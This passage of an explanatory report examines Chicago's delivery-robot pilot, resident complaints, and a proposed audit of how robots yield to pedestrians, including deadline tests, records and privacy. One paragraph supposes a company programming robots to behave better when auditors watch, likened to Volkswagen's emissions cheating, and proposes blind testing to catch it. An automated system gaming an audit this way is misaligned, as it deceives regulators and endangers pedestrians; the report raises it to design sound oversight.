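The system therefore formally worked in that case, but Gordon-Washington struggled to find anyone who would record her complaint. A state consumer office sent her to the parking authority, which doesn't regulate the robots. If a company decides that an encounter isn't an "incident," the state will usually hear about it only from someone as persistent as she was. A robot blocking a wheelchair user without touching them is the kind of event most likely to go unreported.

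### Chicago's pilot

In July 2022, Chicago Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed a pilot program for delivery robots, and the City Council approved it that year. Under the proposal described in the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), companies would need an "emerging business" permit. City officials would set the permit's terms without going back to the Council, and each company would be limited to certain zones.

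The city's transportation commissioner wanted to know whether robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users." This is a demanding goal because a robot can inconvenience many people without injuring any.

Coco received its permit in November 2024, and Serve Robotics received one in September 2025. The city had said the permits would last two years and could not be renewed, but McDevitt reported in The Daily Line that a 2025 ordinance proposed extending Coco's. A city spokesperson said the company and the city needed more time to test whether Coco's business was viable. The ordinance would also have allowed advertising on the robots.

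The permit requires the companies to report injuries related to their robots, according to CBS News. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) adds that two city departments review monthly reports from both firms. The city therefore receives more information than most regulators do. But injury counts don't show residents how often a robot blocks a curb ramp.

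Josh Robertson of Lincoln Park started a petition after a robot came toward his family and they instinctively got out of its way. The petition asks Chicago to pause its delivery robot program until the city releases its findings on safety and disability access, holds a public hearing and sets clear rules. By December 8, 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By May 2026, the petition had more than 4,300 signatures and 1,000 incident reports.

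The most common complaint in the early entries was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Some entries described collisions. Anthony Jonas turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and cut his eyelid on its visibility flag, and he needed stitches. Nothing in his account suggests that the robot was short of time.

Incident entries rose from about 15 to about 23 per 100 signatures. The robots may have become more of a nuisance, winter snow may have narrowed the sidewalks, or people who had already signed may have come back to report something new.

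In December 2025, Chicago added a category for robots to 311, its system for non-emergency requests and complaints, according to GRASP Lab. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) describes 311 as the city's primary channel for such complaints, so more residents probably know about it than about a petition. But complaints alone can't show how often robots fail to yield.

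If Chicago's roughly 100 robots each met 100 pedestrians a day, they would have 1.8 million encounters in six months, and 1,000 complaints would be one for every 1,800 encounters. But if only one affected person in 100 complained, one encounter in 18 would have caused a problem. The same number of complaints could therefore come from a rare problem or a common one. To tell which, the city would need a count of encounters and a record of what happened in a sample of them.

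Local politicians have had to decide without those numbers. Early in 2026, Coco and Serve wanted to expand throughout the 1st Ward. Alderman Daniel La Spata refused after 83.7% of residents who answered a survey strongly disagreed with the plan. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer such surveys, but the result was direct evidence of what some residents wanted, and La Spata had no published measurements to weigh against it.

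After robots broke two bus shelters that March, Mayor Brandon Johnson described the pilot as a way to see what works and what needs improvement, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026). The two departments said they were in contact with the companies to "better understand the circumstances," Government Technology reports. When several Coco robots crowded a sidewalk one morning in August, the company apologized for the inconvenience, according to ABC7 Los Angeles. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so an injury report would not cover the incident.

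The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. As of early December 2026, no decision to renew or end it was known, but the fleet is still growing. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports a new service area with more than 48,000 residents. Because officials set the permit terms, they could probably still require an audit of how the robots yield to people before the Council votes.

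### What an audit would measure

Researchers have already done much of the work needed for standards and audits. In their guidelines for evaluating social navigation, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals without making things worse for the people around it. They list eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (making its intentions clear), politeness, social competency, understanding other people, proactivity and responding to context. They also recommend describing test scenarios precisely enough for others to repeat them.

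These principles cover more than yielding, and a robot can do well on most of them even if people keep stepping aside for it. An audit for a city would need a narrower set of measurements.

The most basic audit measure is the yield rate, the share of conflicts in which the person passes first without having to change speed or direction. Auditors can identify conflicts from video by projecting the paths of the person and the machine a few seconds ahead to see whether they meet. They also have to record what the person did, because a robot that stops only after the person has stepped onto the grass has not yielded.

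Auditors need a separate yielding rate for each type of pedestrian, because a robot can have a high overall rate while often failing to yield to a small group. For example, if a robot yields to 95% of 980 people who walk without difficulty but only 30% of 20 wheelchair users, its overall rate is still 93.7%.

An audit would also need far more than 20 encounters with wheelchair users. It would need about 200 encounters in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the yield rate from 90% to 80%. Observers in Pittsburgh rarely saw anyone with a visible disability in 25 hours, so waiting on a street corner would take too long. An audit could instead pay people who use wheelchairs, walking frames or white canes to travel along the robots' usual routes.

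Paid testers know they are being watched, and may be bolder or more careful than usual. Auditors could check for this by comparing video of some testers with video of ordinary passersby. Children should not be testers, since a robot that fails could hurt them. To test how robots respond to children, auditors could use child-sized dummies on a closed course, although a dummy doesn't run or change its mind like a child.

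The second measurement is pedestrian delay. Each tester travels the same stretch several times without a robot and several times with one. Auditors should report the worst-tenth delay alongside the mean, as in the PopNavShift simulation. They should also count how often someone leaves the sidewalk, which can be dangerous even when it causes no delay.

Blocking time should be measured separately because a robot can obstruct a sidewalk even when nobody is nearby. A robot blocks the way whenever it leaves less width beside it than a wheelchair needs, about 91 centimeters. A robot 57 centimeters wide always blocks a sidewalk 1.4 meters wide, because it leaves at most 83 centimeters. Auditors could record how many minutes per day each robot blocks the way, with separate totals for waiting for orders, breakdowns and encounters.

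City rules can be much too coarse to help people who are short of time. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) defines a robot that is inactive for up to an hour as "dwelling" and one that is inactive for longer as "parking." These categories may be useful for managing curb space, but a wheelchair user at a blocked ramp has a serious problem within the first minute.

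### The same route with and without a deadline

The measurements so far show how well a robot yields, but not whether it was short of time. Auditors have to run the same route with and without a deadline to find that out.

Suppose two robots both yield in 70% of conflicts when their deliveries are late. When they have plenty of time, the first still yields in 70% and the second in 90%. The first robot probably fails to recognize people or predicts their movements badly, and promising customers a later delivery time would not help. The second yields less when it is late. An audit of late deliveries alone would give both robots the same score and might lead the city to demand the wrong fix.

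Ordinary delivery records can't replace this test because orders and crowds tend to peak at the same time, as they did in Seoul. Auditors have to assign the deadline at random and use the same testers on the same stretch at similar times of day. The testers and the people who score the videos should not know which trips are late. With about 60 conflicts in each condition, auditors would have a good chance of detecting a drop in yielding from 90% to 70%.

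If a company set the delivery deadlines for an audit, it would know which robots the auditors were watching. It might program those robots to yield more readily, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. Auditors could avoid this by ordering meals as ordinary customers and having the restaurant load a random selection of them ten minutes late. The robots would start those trips with less time to spare, and the company would have no reason to suspect a test.

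This method detects only time pressure that varies from trip to trip. If a company tuned every robot to hurry all the time, as Waymo made its whole fleet more assertive, the two sets of trips would look alike. Engineers could detect constant time pressure by replaying recorded encounters through the planner with a smaller penalty on delay. If the robot then waited for people it had originally pushed past, the penalty was at least part of the reason it hadn't waited before.

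A replay gives less certain evidence than a street test because the recorded pedestrian can't respond to what the robot does differently. It can show that the planner would have made the robot wait, but not what would have happened next.

### What a robot has to record

Video from the sidewalk is not enough to interpret the result. If a robot goes first on a late trip, its records should show whether the person or software that made the decision had been given the deadline.

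| Record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Promised delivery time and expected arrival | A late trip and one with time to spare |
| Planner settings and software version | A change in how the robot drives and a busier street |
| People detected, with their predicted paths | A perception fault and a choice to go first |
| Whether software or a person was in control | The planner's decision and an operator's |
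| What the operator saw, and how quickly they answered | A poor picture and a rushed answer |
| Reason for each stop | Waiting for a person and a breakdown |

All the records need a common clock. If the operator's screen is two seconds behind the robot's log, an investigator could conclude that the operator ignored a pedestrian who had not yet appeared on the screen.

Records like these could show whether a person was driving the Starship robot when it reversed into Trudy Perez, and whether the order was late when a Coco operator chose to drive a robot through a Chicago bus shelter.

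ISO's planned series includes two useful pieces: a journey data recorder, whose details ISO has not yet published, and the "TripPlan," an electronic message that gives a robot the schedule, map and rules for a trip. If companies kept TripPlans, an auditor could see what schedule a robot had received before it met a pedestrian. The overview attributes any apparent agency in a robot to its fleet operators and remote operators, so the records should also include the instructions those people gave.

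### What operators could object to

Storage is probably not the main expense of all this, although companies could object to the total cost. If each robot recorded a kilobyte of positions, detections and settings ten times a second, a fleet the size of Serve's, with about 790 robots running 12 hours a day, would produce roughly 10 terabytes a month. That fits on one large hard drive. Video takes far more space, but robots could keep it only for the half minute around each conflict.

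Testers cost more. An audit with four types of pedestrian, two deadline conditions and 60 conflicts in each combination needs 480 conflicts. At ten minutes per conflict and $50 an hour, the testers would cost about $4,000, not counting the salaries of the people who plan the routes and score the videos. With 200 conflicts in each combination, the testers would cost about $13,000. That is modest for a company with hundreds of robots in a city, but it could be a burden for a newcomer with five. A city could share the cost or scale the audit to the size of the fleet.

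Privacy is a more serious objection. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, according to CBS News, and most of the people they film never agreed to it. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026) reports that in October 2026, two class actions accused the companies of illegally collecting biometric information. A rule that made companies keep more video of bystanders could add to the problem.

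Auditors can do most of their work with positions, speeds and the type of pedestrian, without recording faces, and the paid testers can consent in advance. But even a log without faces can identify someone. If only one person on a block uses a power wheelchair and leaves home at 8:15 every morning, a record of "wheelchair user, 8:15" identifies that person. Auditors should therefore work with the detailed logs under access controls, delete them after a fixed period and publish only totals for large groups.

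Deleting records quickly can also hurt injured pedestrians, who may need them months later. Serve and Coco say they review all the evidence, including video, when someone reports a safety issue. A sensible rule would be to delete records of ordinary encounters soon but keep those of any collision or complaint until it is settled.

The last objection is that an audit could reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as planner settings that a company may have spent years tuning. Most of the audit does not require access to those settings. Yield rates, delays and blocking times describe what happens on a public sidewalk, so auditors can measure them from outside, as the draft ISO test does.

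For the replay test, someone has to change the penalty on delay and run the software again. The company's engineers could do this while an independent auditor watches, so the company would not have to release its settings. The public would then have to trust the auditor. A city could reduce this reliance on the auditor by publishing the test procedure and the yield rates while keeping the planner's weights confidential. Residents could still compare different companies' robots.
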